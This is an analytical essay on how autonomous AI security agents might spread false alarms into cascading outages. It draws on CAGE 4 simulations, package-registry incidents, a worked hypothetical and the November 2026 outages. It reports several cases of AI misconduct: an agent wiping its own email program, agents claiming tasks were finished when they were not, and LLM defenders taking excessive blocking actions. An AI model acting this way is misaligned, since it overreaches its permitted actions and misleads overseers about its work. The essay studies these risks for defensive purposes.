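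A defender can examine a machine, remove a malicious process, restore a machine from a clean copy, set up a decoy or block traffic between zones. The five defenders share one score made up entirely of penalties, so a score closer to zero is better. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe penalties for work that users lose, services they cannot reach and damage that the attacker completes. Restoring a healthy machine takes it out of use for a while and can lose the team points. Rice and colleagues also found a further one-point penalty for each order to restore a machine, which the contest's published list omits.

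Each defender can send the others one byte, or eight yes-or-no signals, per turn. The contest does not specify what the byte means. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used five of the signals to show which defenders' networks suspicious activity had come from. Two more gave the severity of the sender's own situation, from no compromise to an attacker with full control of a machine. The last showed whether the sender was busy. A defender could therefore learn that a neighbour had reported an attack, but not what the neighbour had seen or how certain it was, so it could not check for a false positive.

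Castro and colleagues tested teams of language models only, teams trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), and a mixed team with one language model. They read the reasons that OpenAI's o3-mini gave for 499 decisions in the mixed team. The model removed processes as a precaution and blocked traffic between zones when other defenders reported a possible compromise. It preferred decoys or further analysis when the reported compromise was less severe. It sometimes misread the byte that carried these reports and attributed one defender's message to another.

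An interaction cascade needs reactions like these. A defender that attributes a message to the wrong neighbour might also block the wrong zone. Castro and colleagues did not check how many of the reports were false, or whether a block in one zone led to new reports from other zones.

The teams made up only of language models did badly. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in all five positions, the average score was −2,547, compared with −493 for the team trained by reinforcement learning. Each setting had only two runs of 500 turns, but the gap is several times larger than the variation between runs. Against an attacker that focused on damaging critical services, the score was worse with the language models than with no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which penalises lost service but not an attacker's quiet control of a machine. But lost service is also the harm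 that excessive protective actions cause, so the result should worry anyone who plans to let such agents block traffic. The paper does not separate the penalties caused by the defenders from those caused by the attacker.

The audit by Rice and colleagues shows that the score measures false positives poorly. They examined KEEP, a widely used defender trained by reinforcement learning, which Castro and colleagues also used as a baseline. Only 45.6% of the machines that KEEP restored met its own test of a correct decision. Hand-written rules met the same test 65.2% of the time, but scored 333 points worse when they sent their orders immediately, almost entirely because of the one-point penalties.

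Those penalties accumulated because the simulator silently discards any order that reaches a defender still busy with its previous action, but still penalises a discarded restore. KEEP checks whether it is busy before it acts. When Rice and colleagues added an automated supervisor that could override the defenders, holding its orders until a defender was free improved the score by about 25 points a run. With a more destructive attacker, the improvement was 173 points for KEEP and 316 for another leading defender. The interference therefore came from a supervisor giving orders that the defenders could not carry out, rather than from one defender disrupting another.

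The discarded orders also make a cascade harder to measure. A researcher who counted protective actions from a language model's written decisions would include some that never happened, and could overestimate the gain. Castro and colleagues did not give o3-mini the option of waiting, so its decisions may include such orders.

Researchers could test this directly in this simulator by running the same scenario twice, inserting one false report from one defender the second time, and counting the extra blocks and restores by the other four defenders. They could then repeat the test with messages switched off to find how much of the spread depended on them. Rice and colleagues have already built a recorder that captures the actions carried out and, in some runs, which machines the attacker actually controlled.

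Some later work has moved to simpler settings. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a language model to guide a reinforcement-learning defender during training. It tests the method on the first two CAGE Challenges, which have only one defender, so there are no other defenders for it to disrupt.

### Why a real case would be hard to see

None of the studies above documents a real security agent reacting wrongly to another agent's protective action. Copied antivirus verdicts come close, but the vendors copied a classification and did not mistake a quarantine for an attack.

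The nearest example involves Ash, one of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher emailed Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the secret and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email program. Ash lost access to its online mailbox, but the message remained there. Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A day later, acquaintances told the lab that an outside agent had treated the episode as credential theft and put Ash on an "arrests" list. But the listing has since disappeared, Shapira and colleagues learned of it second-hand, and they do not report that it led anyone to block Ash.

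The lack of cases may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. Rice and colleagues know of no working network whose defender learned its responses by reinforcement learning, and most language-model agents in 2026 still needed approval for serious actions. But playbooks act without approval, and two of them could react to each other.

If one company's mistaken block led a supplier's software to isolate its own server, the two companies might not realize that the block had caused the isolation. The blocking company's log would show a suspicious address and a block, and the supplier's log would show a burst of failed connections and an isolation. Both actions would look justified, and only someone who compared the logs would see the link. The companies would have little reason to compare them unless the outage lasted long enough for someone to complain. If staff reconnected the server within an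 hour, they would probably record an ordinary false positive.

Even with both logs, investigators could struggle to tell a cascade from a common-cause failure, such as an error in a shared blocklist. The order of events helps only if the companies' clocks agree, and even then it doesn't prove that one block caused the next, as Zhu and colleagues' data on antivirus labels showed.

An agent's explanation could also mislead investigators. The o3-mini defender sometimes named the wrong sender, and Shapira and colleagues found that several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

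Public records of AI incidents are unlikely to fill the gap because they tend to depend on press reports of harm. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, that classes research on interacting agents as a hazard because the coverage reported no actual harm. Software wrote the entry's summary and reasoning. A supplier that lost an afternoon's work to two mistaken blocks would probably not appear in such a monitor.

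Companies could make these cases easier to find by recording the evidence behind each protective action, including whether it came from another organisation's agent. An investigator could then trace a block to the report that triggered it, and from there to what the reporting agent had seen.

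## How a false alarm could spread among security agents: a worked example

The example below is hypothetical, with fictional companies and numbers, because there is no documented case. Most of its steps have real counterparts.

The example involves a package, which is reusable code that programmers download from a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A build turns a company's own code and the packages it uses into a working program. Many companies run builds automatically, dozens of times a day.

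### A harmless update

At nine in the morning, the maintainers of a package that formats dates publish an update. Three thousand companies use the package. The new version contains compressed code that is hard to read, and it downloads a list of time zones from an address it has never used before. Both are common in malware. A security agent at an insurance company decides the update is malicious, blocks it on the insurer's machines, and reports it to the registry and to a feed that other companies' agents read.

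A bank's agent, which had let the update through, counts the insurer's report as evidence, blocks the update and files its own report. The registry now has two reports and quarantines the package, so builds fail at the companies that need it. At an airline, build tools keep requesting a file that is no longer available, and a half-finished release leaves some services unable to start. These symptoms look much like those of an intruder tampering with the build system, so the airline's monitoring agent revokes the build system's credentials. Other programs that use those credentials then fail, which gives the agent more signs of an attack.

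### Which steps have already happened

Registries quarantine packages based on reports. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a status that hides a project from installers until an administrator clears or deletes it. The status applies to the whole project because PyPI judged that quarantining single releases would add complexity for a rare case. A company still using last year's version would normally escape a bad update, but a quarantine could cut off its access to the package.

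The post also proposed an automatic quarantine after two reports from vetted researchers, or one from a vetted researcher and one from any other user. Under that rule, the insurer's and the bank's agents could not have removed the package unless a vetted researcher had made the same mistake. By March 2026, PyPI had an automatic system that gave extra weight to trusted reporters' findings. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), it quarantined the package telnyx, which did contain malware, 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report.

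Language models already help produce such reports. *26th March 2026* (Willison, 2026) links to an account by Callum McMahon, who reported malware in another Python package, LiteLLM. McMahon used Anthropic's Claude, which correctly confirmed that the code was malicious and suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

PyPI's early record with quarantines was also good. Administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and later cleared only one, whose owner had broken the rules on obfuscated code. But people chose those projects one at a time, and a typical malware report concerned a project with a single release. So the record is weak evidence of how often an automatic rule would wrongly remove a package that thousands of companies use.

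Stylus, a widely used npm package, was wrongly labelled as malware on 23 July 2025. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* (2025) reports that an account linked to Stylus had published a different package that was malicious. The account was banned, and every package associated with it, including Stylus, received the malware label. It is unclear whether a person or a program decided this. npm replaced Stylus with an empty placeholder, and builds that depended on it broke for about 12 hours.

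Some developers also blocked Stylus themselves because of the label. *Stylus*, a thread about a failed build on the web framework Frappe's forum, called the package malicious and quoted npm's notice that it had "contained malicious code". Checkmarx, which sells malware detection for packages, found no evidence of malicious code, and its database listed Stylus correctly.

Automatic checks can act on a wrong label during builds. Vercel's *Blocking malicious npm packages before and during installation* describes how the hosting company checks for blocked npm versions at both stages. The checks protect customers from malicious packages, but a mistaken block stops their builds.

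None of these incidents included a reaction like the airline's. Checkmarx describes frustrated developers and lost hours, but no security agent that mistook the broken builds for an attack. That reaction is the least certain step in the example, and without it the harm would mostly end with the failed builds.

### Calculating the gain

Suppose that *k* agents see each protective action. Each of them treats it as evidence of a threat with probability *p*. An agent that does so then takes a protective action of its own, which others can see, with probability *q*. The gain is then

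*m* = *k* × *p* × *q*

If 20 agents see each action, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.4, the gain is 0.8. The insurer's mistake leads on average to 0.8 further actions, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The total, counting the first, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Now suppose the agents are slightly more suspicious, and *p* is 0.15. The gain becomes 1.2, so each round is larger than the last. After ten further rounds there have been about 32 actions on average, and the total keeps rising. This takes only a small change in each agent's behavior, from ignoring 90% of the actions it sees to ignoring 85%.

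SC Media reports that OWASP, a software security foundation, describes cascading failures among agents in similar terms, as an initial defect that fans out through connected agents and feeds back on itself. In the formula, *k* is the fan-out. A company can reduce *k* by sending its reports to fewer agents, even if it can't change how those agents judge them.

Individual chains would vary widely around these averages. With a gain of 0.8, each of the 20 agents has a 4% chance of acting, so the chance that none of them does is 0.96^20, or 44%. Those chains would end at the first error, while a few long ones would bring the average up to five. Even with a gain of 1.2, about two-thirds of the chains would die out by chance. A group of companies could therefore see several false positives fade away and wrongly conclude that their agents' gain was below one.

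A gain below one is not always enough protection, either. With a gain of 0.8, at least one other agent repeats the insurer's mistake in 56% of cases. If the registry removed a package after any two reports, that one repetition would remove it for all 3,000 companies. The registry's action has a far larger *k* than any company's, so even a small chain that would soon have ended can cause a large outage.

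### Rounds of a minute and rounds of an hour

The gain does not depend on speed. A chain with a gain of 0.8 ends after about five actions whether each round takes a minute or a day. When the gain is above one, speed determines how far the chain grows before somebody corrects the error.

If agents read the feed and respond within a minute, the 32 actions happen in ten minutes. After an hour the formula gives more than 300,000 actions, so the chain would have run out of agents by then. If each round takes an hour, perhaps because the agents collect reports in hourly batches, the total after the first hour is 2.2 actions.

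People can sometimes keep up with hourly rounds. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI had one full-time safety engineer and a few volunteers in 2025, and closed 66% of the malware reports it received that year within four hours and 92% within a day. With a gain of 1.2 and hourly rounds, there would be about seven actions after four hours and about 470 after a day, so a correction in the first four hours would prevent most of the harm. With one-minute rounds, a correction at that speed would come far too late.

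These times are for handling malware reports in general, and clearing a package wrongly labeled malicious may take longer. Stylus's maintainers needed about half a day and a social media campaign to clear theirs.

### Ten servers that share a load

So far the agents have affected one another through reports and the registry. They can also do so without exchanging information, by using up spare capacity.

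Suppose the airline's login service runs on ten servers, each of which can handle 100 requests a second and receives 70. Four teams look after the servers, and each team has its own security agent. Some of the servers have the new version of the date package, so the agents start isolating those servers. With one server gone, the other nine each receive about 78 requests a second. With three gone, the other seven each receive 100 and are at capacity. If a fourth goes, the remaining six receive 700 requests a second in total but can handle only 600.

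Logins now time out. People and programs try again, which adds to the load, as retries do in cloud service overloads. A monitoring agent sees thousands of repeated login attempts and slow servers, which could be a password-guessing attack. If it isolates the server with the most failed logins, the remaining five servers each receive 140 requests a second, and the signs of an attack get stronger.

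A group of servers can generally lose a share of its machines equal to its spare capacity, here 30%. Real services have problems somewhat earlier, because queues lengthen as servers approach their limits.

The first three isolations trigger no further actions, so the gain measured at that point would be zero. The fourth starts a chain that can take down the service. The stop-loss orders in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* had a similar tipping point. The limit on isolations has to apply to the login service as a whole, because four agents limited to one server each could still isolate four. Something must therefore count the isolated servers across all four teams.

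### Cutting the links between agents

Hammond and colleagues list the spread of errors through a network and correlated failures among similar agents as separate risks. In the package case, either would lead hundreds of companies to block a harmless update on the same morning. A researcher with a simulator could tell them apart by running the case twice with the same first error and cutting every link between the agents in the second run. Only the harm from correlated failures would remain in that run.

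Most cases would fall in between. Suppose 300 agents block the update when they can see one another's actions, and 60 do so when they cannot. The 60 share a fault, perhaps a model that flags compressed code as suspicious, and the other 240 block the update in reaction to other agents. Using more varied models might reduce the 60, but preventing most of the harm would require changing how agents treat one another's reports.

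The result depends on what the researcher counts as a link. Cutting the feed would not stop the login service from overloading, because the agents would still affect one another through the servers they share. A researcher who cut only the feed would therefore wrongly call the overload a common-cause failure. A link is anything through which one agent's action changes another agent's data, which here includes the feed, the registry's quarantine and the shared servers.

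Cutting these links one at a time, much as Wang and Saxena tested their controls separately, could also show which one spreads most of the harm.

Nobody can rerun a real incident, but some companies may have been less connected than others when it happened, so we can compare their outcomes. According to Checkmarx, companies that kept their own copies of npm packages had a much shorter Stylus outage or none. This suggests that most of the harm came through the registry, although companies that keep copies may also have better security teams. By this test, Stylus was mainly a common-cause failure. Even if developers couldn't have seen one another's blocks, the placeholder would still have broken their builds.

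The researcher also has to cut the links right after the first error. An hour later, much of the harm has already happened, and an overloaded login service may stay overloaded even though no agent is still isolating servers.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the case with a gain of 1.2 and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Gain | Average number of actions after ten further rounds |
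|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 32 |
| Half of the agents use a model with *p* = 0.05 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Each round takes an hour instead of a minute | 1.2 | 32, but ten hours later |
| People refuse one proposed action in ten | 1.08 | 17 |
| People refuse half of the proposed actions | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Mixing models helps in the table because it lowers the average *p* from 0.15 to 0.10. This assumes that every agent's audience contains both models. If one vendor's customers mostly read one another's reports, the gain among them is still 1.2, and the chain grows inside that group even if agents outside it rarely repeat the alarm.

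The estimate of *p* may also be too low if the agents' errors are correlated. If *p* were 42%, the rate calculated earlier for two such agents, and *q* were 0.4, six readers per report would be enough to push the gain above one.

A delay doesn't change the gain, but it gives people time to correct the mistake. Registries and package installers already use delays. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that npm now holds each new package for five to fifteen minutes while an automated system checks it for malware. The check still let through four packages containing an exact copy of a worm known since May.

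PyPI recommends a longer delay called a dependency cooldown, in which a company's installer ignores any version published in the last few days. In the fictional case, a company with a three-day cooldown would not have needed the new version yet and would have had time to learn that it was harmless. The cooldown would not have helped once the registry hid the whole project. PyPI also warns that cooldowns delay urgent security fixes. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for such fixes by default.

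A delay also has to work on the machine doing the installation. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a contributor to the software project Nx who installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published. The project had set a seven-day cooldown, but the installer was too old to support the setting and installed the package anyway.

Human approval lowers *q*. To bring a gain of 1.2 below one, people must refuse more than one in six of the actions that agents propose in response to a false positive. They may not manage that if they approve most requests by habit. npm's *Incident report* on a mistake of January 2018 shows how human approval can fail. A spammer had published a package containing the description of a legitimate one, timed-out, so npm's automated system linked the author of timed-out to the spammer. An employee acted on this without looking further,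 removing the author and all 102 of their packages. Staff had used the same removal tool thousands of times in the months before.

The employee realised the mistake within 60 seconds, but npm took 41 minutes to restore the account and about an hour and a half to restore most of the packages. In the meantime, other users had published packages under 11 of the vacant names. None was harmful, though an attacker could have used the same opening. npm concluded that reviewers should see a package's age, its number of versions and how many other packages depend on it. Any of these would have shown that the author was not a spammer. It also planned to automate clear-cut cases so that staff would make fewer repetitive decisions. Asking people for fewer approvals, and giving them better information for each, would probably lower *q* more than asking them to confirm everything.

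Finally, each report could include its original source. Suppose an agent receives five reports about the date package, all repeating the insurer's. If it treats each as new evidence and has a 15% chance of being convinced each time, there is a 56% chance that at least one will convince it. If it can see that all five trace back to the insurer, it counts them as one report and the chance stays at 15%.

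A registry could use the same information. A contributor to *Malware Triage Volunteer Opportunities?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, suggested automatically removing a project once a set number of reporters with different affiliations had reported it, and noted that existing reporters' findings overlapped a good deal. But two reporters from different companies may both have read the insurer's report, so affiliation is only a rough substitute for knowing what each examined. Labelled sources also don't help when five agents examine the file separately and make the same mistake.

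### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes an endless supply of agents that have not yet acted. As a chain spreads, it reaches more agents that have already blocked the package, so the gain falls, an effect called saturation. Suppose 1,000 agents could react, each acts at most once, and each action reaches 20 of them at random. With a starting gain of 1.2, the gain drops to one after a sixth of the agents have acted, and the chain then shrinks. About 310 agents would act in total, according to the standard formula for epidemics in which people catch a disease only once. With a starting gain of 2, the total would be about 800. A gain slightly above one therefore need not affect everyone, but it could still put about a third of the companies out of action.

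The model also keeps *p* constant, while real agents may grow more suspicious as reports accumulate. A gain that starts at 0.8 could then rise above 1 after a few unlucky rounds. A public correction from the maintainers would lower the gain, if agents read corrections as readily as warnings. The antivirus engines that Zhu and colleagues studied seemed to follow new detections more readily than withdrawals.

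The example's largest omission is real attacks. Every change that lowers the gain for a harmless update also slows the response to a malicious one. People downloaded the infected versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined the package. If agents at other companies had believed the first report and blocked those versions within a minute, they would have prevented many of the later downloads. But an agent reading such a report cannot yet know whether the update is malicious, like LiteLLM's, or harmless, like the date package's. The formula doesn't include how often such reports are true or how much harm a wrongful block does compared with a missed attack, and a company needs to know both to choose *p* and *q*.

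## Where the comparison with financial markets holds and where it fails

The flash crash has more complete records than any other case of automated systems harming one another, which helps explain why writers on AI agents return to it. The table compares it with two cases from computing and the fictional example in which security agents block a harmless software update.

| | Flash crash, 2010 | Copied antivirus verdicts | AWS outage, 2025 | Security agents (fictional package) |
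|---|---|---|---|---|
| What links the systems | Public prices and trading volume | Shared samples and verdicts | Shared database, health checks | Reports, credentials, a registry, shared servers |
| Speed | Minutes | Days to months | Hours | Minutes or hours, depending on how often agents read reports |
| Similarity of the systems | Different strategies, some with similar rules | Different engines, some with shared parts | Copies of the same programs | Unknown, but language models tend to make the same errors |
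| What absorbs the shock | Buyers who think the price is too low | Vendors that ignore rivals' verdicts, lists of clean files | Spare capacity | Spare servers, delays, people who refuse actions |
| How it ended | A five-second pause, then buyers returned | Each vendor corrected its own system | Engineers cut the load and switched off automatic removals | Somebody has to find and correct the first error |
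| Could the damage be undone? | Partly, by cancelling trades | Mostly, by releasing files | Service yes, lost hours no | Access yes, lost work no |

The table omits Knight Capital's trading error and the false Associated Press headline because programs reacting to one another played little part in them.

### What carries over

The selling program of 2010 relied on trading volume, and antivirus vendors relied on the number of rivals that had flagged a file. In both cases, other programs had distorted the number. A security agent that counts reports or failed logins has the same weakness when other agents' actions produce them. This is the best-supported part of the analogy because the antivirus cases come from security itself.

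The comparison also holds for protective withdrawal. Share-trading firms left the market in 2010 to protect themselves, trading halts in 2015 removed prices that other traders needed, and AWS's health checks took working machines out of service. Suppose forty companies exchange orders through one supplier, and a false alarm leads some of their security agents to disconnect from it. Each disconnection spares one company a small risk of infection but takes orders away from those still connected. If their agents treat the missing orders as another sign of trouble, more companies will disconnect.

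Security agents that respond to reports within a minute would act too quickly for people to follow, as trading algorithms did in 2010, when the exchange's safeguard stopped trading before any person could have understood what was happening. But delaying every participant equally would do little harm in a market and serious harm in security. Trading firms race one another, so if every trader had to wait one second, nobody would lose their place in the queue. Security teams race attackers, who would gain ten minutes if every security agent had to wait that long.

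### A falling price attracts buyers

Everyone who trades the E-mini sees the same price, so a sudden drop reaches all of them at once. Security has no equivalent number that everyone watches. When a company blocks a supplier, the supplier may notice, as may subscribers to any feed that reports the block. A cascade would have to spread through contracts, subscriptions and shared services, and it could not reach a company that shared none of these with the others. This should make a security cascade smaller than a market crash, unless it passes through a registry or login service that thousands of companies use. It also makes the cascade harder to notice, because nobody sees a running total of blocked suppliers the way millions of people could see the Dow falling on 6 May 2010.

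Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. If a share worth $100 sells for $60, a buyer who recognises the mistake makes $40, and the profit grows as the price falls. A mistaken block, by contrast, becomes harder to correct as it spreads, because the more agents have blocked a supplier, the guiltier it looks and the less willing the next company is to reconnect.

Suppose a customer's agent has disconnected a supplier, and the customer's staff now think there is a 2% chance that the supplier is infected. An infection would cost the customer $1 million, so the expected cost of reconnecting is $20,000. Staying disconnected costs the customer $2,000 a day and the supplier $15,000 a day. After two days the companies have lost $34,000 between them, which is more than the expected cost of reconnecting, but the customer has lost only $4,000 and has little reason to hurry. The supplier has lost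 $30,000 and urgently needs to reconnect, but it cannot lift the block. The maintainers of Stylus, the npm package wrongly labelled as malware, were in the supplier's position for half a day.

Security vendors have some incentive to restore a wrongly blocked system, since antivirus vendors that quarantined good software annoyed their customers and spent money on fixing the problem. But that incentive works over months, while a bargain hunter's works in seconds. Even so, bargain hunters are not reliable, as both 2010 and August 2015 showed.

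Another difference is that a trading halt stops everyone, including a manipulator such as Navinder Sarao, while a pause in protective actions stops only the defenders.

### Records and cancelled trades

Investigators had a record of every futures trade on 6 May 2010 and still disagreed about the causes of the crash. Those studying a security cascade would start with a much less complete record, because each company keeps its own logs.

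Exchanges could cancel the worst trades because a trade moves money from one party to another. When an investor sold a $40 share for a cent, the buyer gained what the seller lost, so reversing the trade returned both to where they started. If a security agent isolates a hospital's booking system for four hours, the lost time can't be returned because nobody gained it.

### The argument that agents will cause cascades

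Hammond and colleagues, Chiodo and Müller, and Wang and Saxena all worry that programs that are each harmless alone could do harm together. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued in a 2025 essay that interacting AI agents need new safeguards. The best version of the argument is that no company can test its agent together with its suppliers' and customers' agents, so the first real test of the combination happens in use. A company tests its own agent, on its own network, against its own idea of an attack. The stop-loss rule in the simulated market would have passed that kind of test.

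The lack of a documented case does little to weaken this argument, since few agents could yet act without approval and a real cascade would be hard to recognise. The argument is weaker on how likely a large cascade is, because several of the warnings share a source and the experiments are small. Financial history does not settle the question either. Given Gao and Mizrach's count of market breakdowns, automated defence might not make outages more common, and might even reduce them.

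### The argument that slow response costs more

Security practitioners start from the attacker's speed. CrowdStrike reports that an intruder takes 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine. According to PyPI's figures, the infected versions of LiteLLM were downloaded almost 800 times a minute until the package was quarantined. A team that waits for a person to read each alert will often respond too late.

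Google reported in November 2026 that some attackers were using language models and agents to work backwards from a security patch to the weakness it repairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The faster attackers can do this, the less time companies have to install a published patch before the weakness can be exploited. In the same article, Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, judged AI better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

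Mistakes look cheap by comparison. In the simulation of alert handling, the automatic policy took about two wrongful actions a day. At $500 in lost work each, these would cost the company $365,000 a year. If a serious breach costs $5 million, automation is worth having as long as it prevents one breach every thirteen years or so. It would still look worthwhile if a breach cost half as much or a mistake cost twice as much.

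This calculation assumes that mistakes arrive one at a time. If a cascade of simultaneous mistakes shut the company down once every ten years, at a cost of $20 million, it would add $2 million a year, more than five times the cost of the routine mistakes. Automation would then have to prevent a breach about every two years to break even. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the frequency and size of a rare event, and nobody has measured either. The calculation also leaves out costs to suppliers and customers, which a company has little reason to count.

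Speed is less useful if the agent is wrong about real attacks, and in that simulation the automatic policy contained fewer real attacks than the human reviewers did. The practitioners still have the stronger argument about known threats on a company's own machines, where a mistake stays local. Their argument is weaker for actions that other organisations' agents will see and react to, because their figures do not cover those reactions.

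### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, email, flights and bank payments in the United States all failed within five days. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that many people online blamed AI agents. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested that AI coding systems might be contributing. The companies' and officials' accounts are a good test of how readily people see several failures as one cascade.

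#### Microsoft, 12 November

Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's final report (2026), published on 20 November, attributes the outage to a defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. A software change introduced the defect in July, but it did no visible harm for more than three months because it appeared only under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests had used older machines and different traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

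Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November. Planned maintenance had taken about 14% of capacity out of service, an automated system had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateways, and North American traffic was reaching its daily peak. Servers began to stop responding, and the software redirected their connections to other servers.

Suppose 100 servers normally share the load equally. If 14 are unavailable, each of the remaining 86 carries 16% more. If ten more stop responding, the last 76 each carry 32% more than usual, before any added traffic from Teams. Redirecting traffic works when one server fails independently, but the spare servers had the same defect, as Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* points out, so each redirection pushed others closer to failing. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says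 three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, said more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Barriers between groups of servers and between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem disabled them.

Recovery was slow because, as in the AWS outage, restarted servers faced all the waiting traffic at once and failed again. This continued until engineers repaired them in large groups. Microsoft's tools for undoing a change were little help because the change was months old.

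The Microsoft outage was therefore both a common-cause failure and an interaction cascade, all within one company. The servers could have absorbed the extra load if they had not shared a defect, and the first failures would have affected fewer customers without the redirection. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. It sells AI tools and so has an interest in ruling them out, but the events in its technical account can be explained without an AI agent.

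#### The FAA, 13 November

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. Radar and radio links had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Early explanations focused on old equipment, and Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that an ageing system had become overloaded.

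On 1 December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account based on a preliminary analysis. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reported that a technician working for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. His first attempt, on 21 October, failed. On 13 November he tried again, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line, and forced the installation through. The router then sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to an FAA figure in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

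L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade of the line, and said it had asked the manufacturer to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the Associated Press that it had received no such request. Both the FAA and L3Harris had a financial interest in the explanation, because the government was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control and L3Harris earns about $1 billion from the FAA for maintaining the network. On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation, so the explanation may change again.

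Bedford called the flood "a cascading event", but his account does not make clear whether the other routers multiplied the messages or passed them on until the old equipment failed. If they only passed them on, a single faulty source did the damage, and disconnecting it would have ended the trouble. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also misbehaved, which suggests a weakness in the design that any of the new routers might have exposed.

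#### United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, 16 November

United delayed departures for an hour or more because it could not give pilots the final weights of their aircraft. About a fifth of its flights that day ran late. The airline saw no sign of a cyberattack, and nothing indicated a connection with the FAA's failure three days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved*. United gave no cause beyond a technology problem, even when the Associated Press asked two days later. It had a similar failure in August 2025, so this one could have happened without a nationwide cascade.

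JPMorgan Chase traced its disruption to a software release that slowed some transactions. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians* reported that it affected other banks' customers only in transactions that involved JPMorgan. That is an ordinary dependency, with no sign that other banks' systems reacted and made the disruption worse. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) reported that Jonathan Gould, who heads the federal regulator of national banks, called the disruption "an isolated incident", though his office planned a closer look.

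#### Was there a common cause?

The timing of the outages is weaker evidence than it seems. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. If major outages happen at random five times a month, any five-day period has about a one in twenty chance of containing three or more, which would happen roughly four times a year. The calculation shows only that the clustering needs no special explanation. It doesn't account for the size of the FAA's failure, which was a much rarer event.

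The experts Walker interviewed mostly agreed. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, saw little in common between the incidents, and Bruce Schneier attributed the search for a pattern to human psychology. Fong-Jones called such outages "cascading failures", but she meant overload spreading inside a system, as it did at Microsoft, rather than one company's failure causing another's.

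A shared pressure to patch quickly is a more plausible cause of the outages. AI tools were finding software vulnerabilities so quickly that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Qualys cited by Vicens and Anand. Some experts they quote suspect that hurried patches caused the outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed patching for a failure of a classified National Security Agency network that week.

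Hurried patching explains the four larger outages less well. Microsoft's faulty change dated from July, and the FAA's router was part of a long-planned upgrade. JPMorgan did not say whether its release was a security patch, and the cause of United's outage is unknown. Where hurried patching was to blame, the outages would have a common cause, because many organisations would have been responding to the same warnings rather than to one another's outages.

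None of the reported accounts involves a security agent acting on a false positive. They are also poor evidence against a cascade started that way, because nobody has shown that agents with the necessary authority were running in these systems. But they should make readers wary of future claims that a busy week of outages repeats the flash crash. In the week these accounts describe, the only cascade with a documented mechanism spread between copies of one company's software and required a defect, reduced capacity, moved traffic and a failed barrier.

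### Which market remedies transfer

A halt that applies to everyone can also work outside financial markets where one body controls what the systems share. The FAA ordered one on 13 November, holding departures while some 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. A package registry or a cloud provider has comparable control over its own service, but nobody has it over all the companies whose agents might react to one another.

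Limits on speed and quantity transfer better, since they don't require judging whether an alarm is true. But a limit based on recent conditions can drift along with a slow collapse, as the price bands did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Limits set separately for each traded security can also interfere with one another, as they did in August 2015. Microsoft plans a related form of containment, dividing its gateways into smaller failure zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

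In 2010 the exchanges chose their threshold for cancelling trades only after the crash. Companies could agree on rules for reversing mistakes in advance, with little effort. The rules could set out who may lift a block and how soon it must be reviewed, which would help the supplier, who now has a strong reason to want the block lifted quickly but no power to lift it.

Shared records are valuable, but they are harder to obtain here than in financial markets. Regulators of futures trading can demand records from every firm in the market, but most companies whose security agents share data answer to no such regulator. Even in the FAA's case, which involved one agency and one contractor, Duffy accused L3Harris of failing to hand over network logs, while the company said officials had been able to access them since the day after the failure.

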